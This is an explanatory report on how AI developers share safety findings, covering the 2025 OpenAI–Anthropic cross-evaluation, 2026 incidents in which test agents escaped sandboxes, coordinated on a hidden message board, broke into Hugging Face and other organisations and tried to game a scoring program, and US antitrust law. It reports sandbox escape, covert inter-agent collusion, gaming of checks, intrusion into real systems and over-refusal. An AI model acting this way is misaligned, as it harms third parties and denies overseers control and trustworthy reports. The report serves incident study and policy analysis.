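| Company | Forum member | Signed the White House accord | Planning the standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
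| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No |
| xAI, Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | No | No | No |

xAI and the chip maker Nvidia have also signed the accord, but it covers internal controls and standards, and signing it doesn't give either company access to the Forum's findings. No Chinese developer takes part in any of the three.

Critics doubt that companies can police themselves. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI. In 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's story, someone who had taken part in the Forum's work thought that new organisations may not solve the problem, and that companies and politicians sometimes create them in response to public worry. Others quoted in the account feared the authority would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers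 of open models.

According to the commentary *Incumbent Advantage*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the leading companies' whole safety campaign as a moat that keeps competitors out. The charge is more convincing against costly standards than against the Forum's agreement, which imposes no rules on outsiders. The agreement could still give its members an advantage, since a company that can't join has to find for itself the flaws that six competitors have already shared with one another.

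The case for a closed channel is also strong, because publication would help attackers and add to the legal and reputational fears that already keep companies silent. Nuclear operators similarly concluded that WANO's peer reviews should be confidential. Legal and reputational fears may also discourage AI companies from telling officials, and Meserole wants the government to clarify when the public could obtain information that companies give it voluntarily.

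These arguments justify keeping the findings secret, but not the rules for handling them. The Egmont Group keeps its cases secret but publishes its rules, including those on refusals and leaks. The Forum may have reasons to withhold parts of its agreement, such as details of its security measures, but it could publish the duties, the conditions on use and the penalties, or state that there are none.

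The Forum also has no published equivalent of WANO's plant visits. It depends on each company to report its own problems and to act on what the others report.

The Forum plans to test sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It hasn't said which companies it will approach, or whether they will have to contribute findings in return.

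## How findings moved between companies: the 2025 joint evaluation and the 2026 test incidents

The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange findings in private, but two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and the dates in the companies' statements show how quickly news of the problem reached other developers.

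### Two competitors test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. They exchanged results to avoid misunderstandings, then both published on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and OpenAI (2025) describes its own.

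Both companies wanted to know what harmful things a model might try if it had the chance, not how often that chance comes up in ordinary use. They ran their tests through the public API, which outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the other's tests could run. The results therefore apply to the models themselves, not to products such as ChatGPT, which can add further filters.

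| | Anthropic tests OpenAI's models | OpenAI tests Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Following the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, made-up answers, scheming |
| Stronger results | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall | Both models were good at obeying the developer's instructions over a user's |
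| Weaker results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | Both resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, and refused up to 70 per cent of questions in tests for made-up answers |

Anthropic relied mainly on an auditing agent, a version of Claude that played a user and invented situations for the other model. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 advised a financial firm that wanted higher fees. The client was a retired 68-year-old widow who was worried about risk and needed a steady income. The model proposed putting 55 per cent of her money into shares and similar investments, including cryptocurrency and funds that use borrowing to triple their gains and losses. It calculated that this would raise the firm's annual fees from about 1 per cent of her savings to about 3 per cent.

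In some of its tests, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models never revealed the password in the simpler version. In another test, Opus 4 identified the trick and stated that it would not reveal the password, but still revealed it.

Neither company found a model dangerous enough to cause alarm. Bowman and colleagues write that no model from either developer was "egregiously misaligned", although all did something concerning in the simulations.

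The results are a poor basis for ranking the models. Anthropic gave OpenAI's models their tools in a text format designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. A Claude model also scored the conversations. OpenAI took some of its tests from attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Anthropic also had less access than OpenAI. It couldn't use tests that require reading a model's private reasoning, while OpenAI quoted passages of Claude's private reasoning in its report.

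### What the two companies learned

OpenAI said the exercise supported its view that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tend to behave more safely. Anthropic's results also pointed to weaknesses that OpenAI was already working on, such as models helping with misuse and agreeing too readily with users. The more unusual tests, including those on whistleblowing, were useful because they covered situations outside OpenAI's normal priorities.

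Bowman and colleagues said they had learned about limitations in Claude from OpenAI's results, and how to improve their own tools from testing unfamiliar models. Both companies reported better behaviour in their next models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But GPT-5 came out in early August, about a month after the testing ended, and OpenAI attributed its improvement on misuse partly to a new training technique. The exercise probably did more to confirm known problems and suggest new tests than to change these two models.

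The two companies also took at least seven weeks after testing ended to publish the results. That is reasonable for a comparison of test methods, and they had each other's results earlier. However, both had to agree in advance to take part, arrange access and assign staff, so this kind of exercise could not serve as an emergency channel.

### Why only released models?

Bowman and colleagues don't explain why the companies tested only released models. Dataconomy reports OpenAI's clarification that GPT-5 was left out because the company had not yet released it, which restates the limit without explaining it. Felstead calls the limit a potential shortcoming but doesn't attribute it to fear of antitrust law.

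Commercial secrecy may be why the companies tested only released models. Testing GPT-5 in June would have shown Anthropic what OpenAI's next product could do weeks before customers saw it, as in exchange B, the sharing of an unreleased model's scores. But if Anthropic had found a serious danger in GPT-4o, the public would already have been exposed to it.

A dispute in the same month showed that a commercial quarrel could cut off safety testers' access, since they can use the same API as a competing product team. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in August 2025 because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude to help build new GPT models. Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI, who had helped arrange the joint exercise, told reporters that the two matters were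 unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, one of Anthropic's testers, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

There is no public sign that the companies have repeated the exercise. Carlini wanted more collaboration, but he and his co-authors expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with another company's models. They thought publishing test materials would help more developers.

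### A warning that stayed inside OpenAI

The 2026 incidents began during training and testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped several of the company's sandboxes (closed test environments) and used a shared software service as a message board.

On 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. On 26 May an agent reached the internet, which the sandbox was supposed to prevent. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who would later have to respond did not learn how significant they were.

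On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff blocked one of the agents' routes, rebuilt the service and accidentally erased the message board. They did not yet understand that agents in separate tests had been cooperating. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and reached the internet again.

Some of these agents were working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. They went looking for its answers and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data and credentials for internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

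By 8 July, four days after the outage, OpenAI had told the supplier of the software service about a flaw that the agents had used. Software companies routinely report such flaws through established channels. OpenAI's timeline includes no similar warning to other AI developers about how the agents had behaved.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was affected, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

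OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attacker. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic searches its records

Anthropic read OpenAI's disclosure and began to search its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic started the review in response to the Hugging Face incident. The company examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

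All three cases came from hacking exercises on practice systems, like those in the government institutes' third joint test. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows. It eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, after it persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. In the third, an internal research model broke into another organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

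| Step | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|
| First known sign | 12 May, first message between agents; 26 May, first unintended internet access | April, earliest incidents |
| Break-in | 10–13 July | April or later |
| Developer discovers it | 19 July, security alert; 20 July, link to Hugging Face | 23 July, search begins; 24 July, all three cases identified |
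| Affected party learns of it | By 16 July, through Hugging Face's own detection; 20 July, OpenAI's role becomes clear | 27 July, Anthropic sends notices, but has not reached one organisation by 30 July |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July |

OpenAI told the public within about a day of learning what its agents had done, and its disclosure led to Anthropic's within nine days. By far the longest delays came before the companies knew about the incidents. About eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access at OpenAI and its public statement. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, although the company found them within a day of starting to look.

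The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either. Hugging Face had its own security team and AI tools searching for intruders, but a smaller organisation may depend entirely on the developer to tell it that a model has taken its passwords.

Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum could have carried a private warning from OpenAI to Anthropic before 21 July, but if it did, that warning didn't prompt the search.

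### One contractor and three developers

OpenAI reported a separate incident on 4 August, and Meta's case became public the same week. Irregular had operated the test environments in both cases and in Anthropic's three, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

Irregular, based in Tel Aviv, tests how well AI models can hack and how well they resist attack. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular attributed Meta's incident to the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular, while Irregular stressed that the models had not escaped from a sandbox or done anything technically sophisticated. Anthropic accepted part of the blame because neither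 it nor Irregular had checked the internet connection properly or watched the tests closely enough.

Meta's case had the same cause as Anthropic's, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's announcement led Meta to find it. Meta may have started its own search after the Hugging Face disclosure, or Irregular may have told it about the problem.

A shared contractor can spread both a mistake and its correction to several developers at once. Although nobody had set Irregular up as an intermediary, it was in a position to act as one after Anthropic notified it on 27 July. It could look for the same fault in the environments it ran for other clients, without any of them having to reveal a secret to a competitor.

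The notice to Irregular could have come sooner. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July and identified the three cases the next day, a Friday, but did not notify Irregular until Monday. If other clients were still using environments with the same fault, their tests could have reached real systems over the weekend.

A contractor also has its own reasons to be cautious about disclosure, since it owes its clients confidentiality and may lose business after a public failure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company timed its public statement so that it and some of the parties involved could finish their disclosures. This may have protected organisations that still had repairs to make, but it also let the companies responsible for the incidents influence when the public heard about them. Irregular now wants the industry to discuss standards for internet access during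 tests and plans to publish a paper on the subject.

In one case the news came from a government: Australia's prime minister disclosed an OpenAI model's access to a government website in September.

### What outsiders were allowed to examine

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate why its agents had behaved as they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They said OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in their report.

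Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) summarised the results in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and also tried to alter its records. OpenAI found that this work was pointless because its version of the scoring program did not run the check the agents were trying to defeat.

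Other developers could use one finding from OpenAI's own investigation without learning how the agents broke in. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked on it. Other developers could look for unsolved tasks in their own tests and give agents an acceptable way to stop.

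This evidence comes from one incident, and most of the activity came from one experimental model. A developer whose models give up more easily might see nothing similar. Still, checking takes little effort, and the statistic would not help a hacker.

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This period includes the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the late-May observations and most of the following week, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained control of a research cluster. The reviewers could therefore study how the agents cooperated. Their assignment did not cover why an early warning failed to reach the right people inside OpenAI, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of that failure.

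METR has since called on AI companies to track such incidents and investigate the worst ones thoroughly, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models and analyse their training data. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The problem is therefore not confined to one company, although a count of known cases can't show how common it is.

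Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review of its own three cases by METR, which would have access to every transcript and be able to run the models involved. It also urged other developers to search their records as it had.

In August, AISI, the British institute, published a report on 122 test runs. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. AISI tests models from several companies, so a fault in its test environments could affect more than one developer, as Irregular's did. By publishing its report, AISI informed them all at the same time.

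### What an earlier private warning could have changed

Suppose OpenAI had sent the other Forum members a two-sentence message at the end of May, telling them that agents in a closed test environment had reached the internet and asking them to check their own. Anthropic needed only a day to find its cases in July. If it had searched as quickly in June, the organisations affected in April would have learned more than a month earlier that a model had broken into their systems.

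Such a message might also have prevented some break-ins, though one sent in May would have come too late for those in April. Anthropic has said only that its earliest incidents date to April, so one or more of its three cases may have happened after May. An early search would probably have exposed the fault in Irregular's environments, and Irregular could have repaired it before further tests for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

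The message would have been safe to send widely. OpenAI's agents had broken out through software flaws that were unknown at the time, while Anthropic's models had an open connection to the internet. A description of OpenAI's flaws would have been dangerous in the wrong hands and would not have helped Anthropic, which only needed a reason to look for its own fault. In exchange A, by contrast, the recipients need the attack method itself to test their models.

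Sharing between competitors would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI already had the most important warning but had failed to pass it from one part of the company to another. A duty to report the May events to an outside body might have forced someone at OpenAI to ask what they meant, but only if the team that noticed them had recognised they were worth reporting.

Faster sharing by Hugging Face could have limited the damage at OpenAI. The two companies were in contact on 16 July, three days before the agents gained control of OpenAI's research cluster. If Hugging Face had shared a list of the stolen credentials that day and OpenAI had searched its records for them, OpenAI might have found its agents in time to stop them. But OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and neither company yet knew that the attacker was inside OpenAI.

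A private warning might also not have persuaded anyone to act. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after a competitor publicly admitted that its models had broken into a well-known company. A confidential note in May about odd behaviour in another developer's training run would have been much easier to ignore.

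## United States antitrust law on sharing between competitors

United States antitrust law applies to cooperation between competitors even when its purpose is safety. It would have applied, for example, if OpenAI had privately warned Anthropic in May 2026 that its agents were reaching the internet. The central statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, which the Justice Department enforces. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings similar cases under its own statute, and customers, competitors and state governments can also sue.

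### Two tests for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of ...". Read literally, this would cover many ordinary business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate companies. Anthropic can delay a model on its own without violating Section 1, but agreeing with Google that both will delay may violate it.

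Courts usually apply one of two tests, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Under one, they treat the most obviously harmful agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se (in themselves). If two developers agreed to charge $30 a month for their chatbots, a court would not ask whether the price was fair or whether they needed the money for safety research.

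Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing harm to competition against benefit. The plaintiff first has to show harm, such as higher prices or slower innovation. The companies can respond by showing a benefit to competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. If two developers exchanged test results and launch dates, they could defend sharing the results as a way to improve their models, but they would have trouble defending sharing the dates, because the tests work without them.

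A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust suit can usually recover three times its loss, so customers who overpaid by $20 million could collect $60 million. The Justice Department can also prosecute the worst agreements as crimes.

### When information alone is enough

Companies can violate Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told competitors, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. They were free to charge a different price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because a seller that knew its rival's price had little reason to go much below it, and the exchange kept prices within a narrow range.

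In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanging information can also make a market work better, so such exchanges are not illegal per se. Lower courts therefore look at the details of each exchange. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed an employee to sue 14 oil companies that had exchanged salary data. The data were recent, detailed and unavailable to the public, which made it easier for the companies to hold pay down.

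The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* that three factors make an exchange riskier: the information is strategic, it is recent, or it identifies individual companies.

Companies can't avoid antitrust risk simply by sending their secrets to a third party, as two recent hotel cases show. Casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn, and guests accused them of using it to fix room rates. A federal appeals court rejected the Las Vegas case in August 2025, but another revived the Atlantic City case in July 2026. The second court relied on allegations that each hotel supplied current, non-public data and knew that its competitors did the same, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

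Lawyers disagree about how clear the law now is. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) argues that both rulings depend on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information. Legal 500 sees more uncertainty, because the guests' allegations also differed in other ways. Both cases concern prices, so they apply to safety findings only by analogy. But an intermediary that collected launch plans from every developer and advised each on when to release a model would look uncomfortably similar to the hotel software. MITRE, the intermediary in American aviation, holds the airlines' flight records, which reveal much less about their commercial plans.

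### Is safety a defence?

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

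In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of views from anonymous antitrust experts, one expert argues that this ruling may stop agencies from weighing lost competition against safety at all. The expert also worries that if safety could justify less competition, companies would soon ask agencies to consider many other social aims.

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to avoid competing to install cleaner equipment first. The companies settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. But the case shows why judges are suspicious of cooperation between competitors, who could use a programme with a good public purpose to make sure that none of them moves too fast.

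Under the rule of reason, a company can still defend an agreement on safety grounds if the agreement makes its product better. A bank that buys an AI model wants one that criminals can't easily trick. If developers share the attacks they find and each repairs its own model, customers get better products and the developers remain free to compete. The engineers argued instead that the public would be safer with less competition. Developers would have to make the same claim to defend an agreement to slow down, but not to defend sharing jailbreaks.

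### Exchanges A, B and C

Courts have little experience with exchanges of AI safety findings, so the older cases allow only an estimate of the risk:

| Exchange | What competitors learn about the sender's business | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a method that defeats several companies' safeguards | Almost nothing | Rule of reason | Low |
| B: dangerous-capability scores of an unreleased model | How strong the next product may be | Rule of reason | Moderate |
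| C: a planned release date that depends on a safety repair | When the next product may arrive | Rule of reason for the exchange alone; possibly illegal per se if the companies agree to delay | High |

In exchange A, the attack is recent, but it has little to do with prices or plans. Each recipient uses it to improve its own models and decides alone how to do so. The antitrust risk rises if the recipients also agree on the repair. For example, if three developers agreed that none would offer a stricter filter than the others, so that none lost customers to a more permissive competitor, they would be limiting competition over safety.

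The scores in exchange B are strategic, recent and specific to one company. If Google learned that OpenAI's next model was much weaker at programming than expected, Google could spend less on improving its own model's programming ability or raise its price. The sender can reduce this risk by reporting only that the model has crossed a danger threshold, or by sending the scores to a government office instead of to competitors. Either choice makes the finding less useful to other developers.

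The date in exchange C could affect competition directly. Suppose two developers are each preparing a model for March because neither wants to launch second. One finds a fault and tells the other that it will wait until June, so the other decides to wait too. Customers get both models three months late. But the second developer may have spent those months on tests it would otherwise have skipped, so the delay could reduce danger as well as competition.

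A single message about a date doesn't prove an agreement, but a court could infer one from a series of messages followed by delays that made sense for each company only if the others also waited. An explicit promise would make the agreement much easier to prove. Felstead considers a coordinated pause, in which developers stop work on dangerous models until they are safe, perhaps the most useful form of cooperation. But he warns that a court could readily treat it as a restriction on output, one of the classic violations of the Sherman Act. The law firm Holland & Knight reaches a similar view in *AI Pacing Agreements*.

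OpenAI's charter could raise this problem. It promises that if a safety-conscious competitor comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could decide to do this alone, but that helping would presumably need the other company's consent, which would supply the missing agreement. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that it may never matter.

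Competitors can face antitrust risk if they agree to delay releases, even when the delay helps the government. Suppose several developers are willing to give American officials 90 days to vet their new models, instead of the 30 in the voluntary framework, but none wants to wait longer than its competitors. They would need to agree on the longer period, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that antitrust fears would probably prevent this.

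### The danger of shutting companies out

A sharing body can also face antitrust claims over the companies it leaves out. If competitors agree to deny another company something it needs, that company can sue them for a boycott, also called a concerted refusal to deal.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court considered the rules of the Associated Press, a cooperative of newspapers that shared news with one another. Members could not sell this news to non-members, and they could make it hard for a direct competitor to join. The Court held that these rules violated the Sherman Act. The Associated Press could still choose its members, but it could not let them exclude a newspaper for competing with theirs.

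*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) later gave such groups more freedom. A buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply shop. The Court said that cooperatives need reasonable rules to work and that an expulsion is not automatically illegal. An expulsion is much more suspect if the group has market power or controls something companies need to compete.

For AI, the clearest dispute so far concerns Project Glasswing. In spring 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. Anthropic gave early access to more than 40 companies that maintain important internet systems, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the security company CrowdStrike. The companies could use the model only to find and repair weaknesses, and they would share what they learned with one another.

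Writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Madhavi Singh argued that the project could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act because members might use the exchange to align their behaviour and because companies outside the project might fall behind. For example, Google could use the model to repair its browser while a smaller browser company waited, and CrowdStrike could learn from the model while smaller security companies had no access. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also absent, and Singh found it unclear how anyone had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

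The charge of an illegal boycott depends on who decided to exclude outsiders. A company can usually choose its own customers, so Anthropic would have a good defence if it picked the partners alone. The boycott case would be stronger if Google and CrowdStrike had helped to keep their competitors out. Singh refers to a collective decision to exclude outsiders but gives no evidence that the members took part in one. Her concern about the exchange between members doesn't depend on who chose them.

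This is a problem for the rule in the earlier four-firm example, which made sharing worthwhile by giving nothing to firms that contributed nothing. A body that used this rule would be deliberately withholding safety findings from competitors. If its members were the largest developers and their findings became necessary for selling a safe model, an excluded start-up would have a serious complaint.

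The 1945 and 1985 cases suggest a safer version of the rule. The body could admit any developer, whatever its size, that contributes what it finds and keeps the material secret. It could apply the same written standard to founders and newcomers, and let an independent person hear appeals. It would also have to consider how much a company can reasonably contribute. A start-up with ten employees may discover only one serious flaw in a year, so a minimum of twelve would exclude it.

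The body could also send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve the fuller exchange for contributors. In exchange A, a small developer would learn which safeguard fails and could protect its users, but it would not receive every member's research. Sending warnings to everyone weakens both the reward for contributing and the claim that the body has kept competitors from something they need.

The Frontier Model Forum requires its members to work at scale, which may be a weak point. There may be good reasons for the requirement, including secrecy, but it also keeps out small companies whose models could have the same flaws.

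### Protection that already exists

American law already gives some assurance to competitors that cooperate. Most of this assurance comes from the antitrust agencies, which can say what they intend to enforce but can't change the Sherman Act.

| Source | What it offers | Main limit for AI findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement on cyber threats | Assurance that properly designed sharing is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns | Covers technical cyber threats, not product plans |
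| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, and ordinary instead of triple damages | Excludes agreements to restrict output |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of a specific plan | Often takes months, and the department can still sue later |
| 2000 collaboration guidelines | Safety zones for low-risk cooperation | Withdrawn in December 2024 |

The 2014 statement is the closest precedent for exchange A. The Justice Department and the FTC had found that companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. On 10 April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as quoted in Just Security. They meant technical details, such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it. A jailbreak is similar to these details,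 the scores in exchange B are less similar, and a release date is clearly different. Congress passed a separate exemption for sharing information about cyber threats 20 months later, in 2015.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is a statute, so courts have to follow it. It covers joint research ventures, including testing and the exchange of research information. Companies that notify the government of their venture can limit any damages to the actual loss, which would reduce the $60 million in the earlier example to $20 million. The law doesn't cover restrictions on output or exchanges of marketing and cost information that the research doesn't reasonably require. Developers could therefore use it to build a joint test for dangerous capabilities, but not to agree on a pause, and probably not to tell one another their launch dates.

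Just Security objects that the law rarely helps with AI safety, because researchers need to share quickly and can't sign a formal contract each time. This is a good objection to relying on the law for individual messages, but a permanent body would need a written agreement anyway, and its members could notify the government of it once.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the company's plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. An answer can take months, which is too slow for a developer that has just discovered a dangerous flaw. A body could instead ask in advance about its rules on who may join, what members may send and who removes commercial details. Singh notes that the department worked faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it approved cooperation between suppliers of medicine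 and protective equipment. A favourable letter doesn't prevent a later case, though it makes one less likely.

The 2000 guidelines included safety zones for some collaborations between competitors. According to ITIF, the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful under the rule of reason if the participants together had no more than 20 per cent of the affected market. Five developers with 3 per cent each would have qualified, but the largest American developers almost certainly would not have. A second safety zone covered joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar work. Forum members researching defences together might have cited xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek as the three groups, but they would have had to show that those companies were doing comparable safety research.

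A separate rule, originally for health care, protected exchanges of statistics. A third party had to manage the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each figure, none could supply more than 25 per cent of it, and the results could not allow anyone to identify a company's own data. The Justice Department withdrew this rule in February 2023. It would have suited a yearly count of incidents, but not reports of working attacks, which need to be shared much sooner than three months and can't be averaged.

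The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024, saying that the text was out of date and failed to address new technology such as AI. They also worried that it created safe harbours without a basis in the statutes. ITIF calls the withdrawal a damaging error because the agencies did not replace the guidelines. The guidelines may have needed revision, but withdrawing them left companies with less to rely on.

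### New guidance, still to come

On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what new guidance on cooperation between competitors should contain. In March, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said companies needed clear and stable guidance (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). A month later, he told a conference that his staff discussed AI companies' cooperation "every single day". He was open to creative solutions but wanted to keep punishing unlawful collaboration (Semafor, 2026, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

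The comment period closed in May, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. Several groups, including RAND, asked the agencies to address AI security. The agencies were still revising the old guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

In September, Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's third-ranking official and by then the head of its antitrust work, said the administration was considering whether to update the cyber threat guidance for AI. Silicon Valley leaders had just asked for an antitrust exemption, but Woodward said none of their companies had contacted his office. He said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

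Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. This is a much larger request than permission to exchange jailbreaks, and agency guidance couldn't grant it.

The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidance on AI safety or competitor collaborations by mid-November. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of experts who were still asking for such guidance. Most of them opposed an antitrust exemption and thought guidance or business review letters would be enough.

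### Who can sue anyway

Guidance would not stop customers or competitors from suing. A legal analysis published by Mondaq points out that a court might find the agencies' view persuasive, but the court wouldn't have to follow it. The developers already face such a case. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the paid subscriptions less valuable.

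The alleged agreement was made largely in public, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google responded favourably the same day. The plaintiffs will have to show that these statements amounted to an agreement and not just a shared opinion. In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether any of the companies broke the law.

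The case concerns pace, as in exchange C, and offers little guidance on whether developers may share attacks. It could still make them more cautious about sharing, because plaintiffs can ask for internal messages, and a conversation about a flaw might also mention that a launch is running late.

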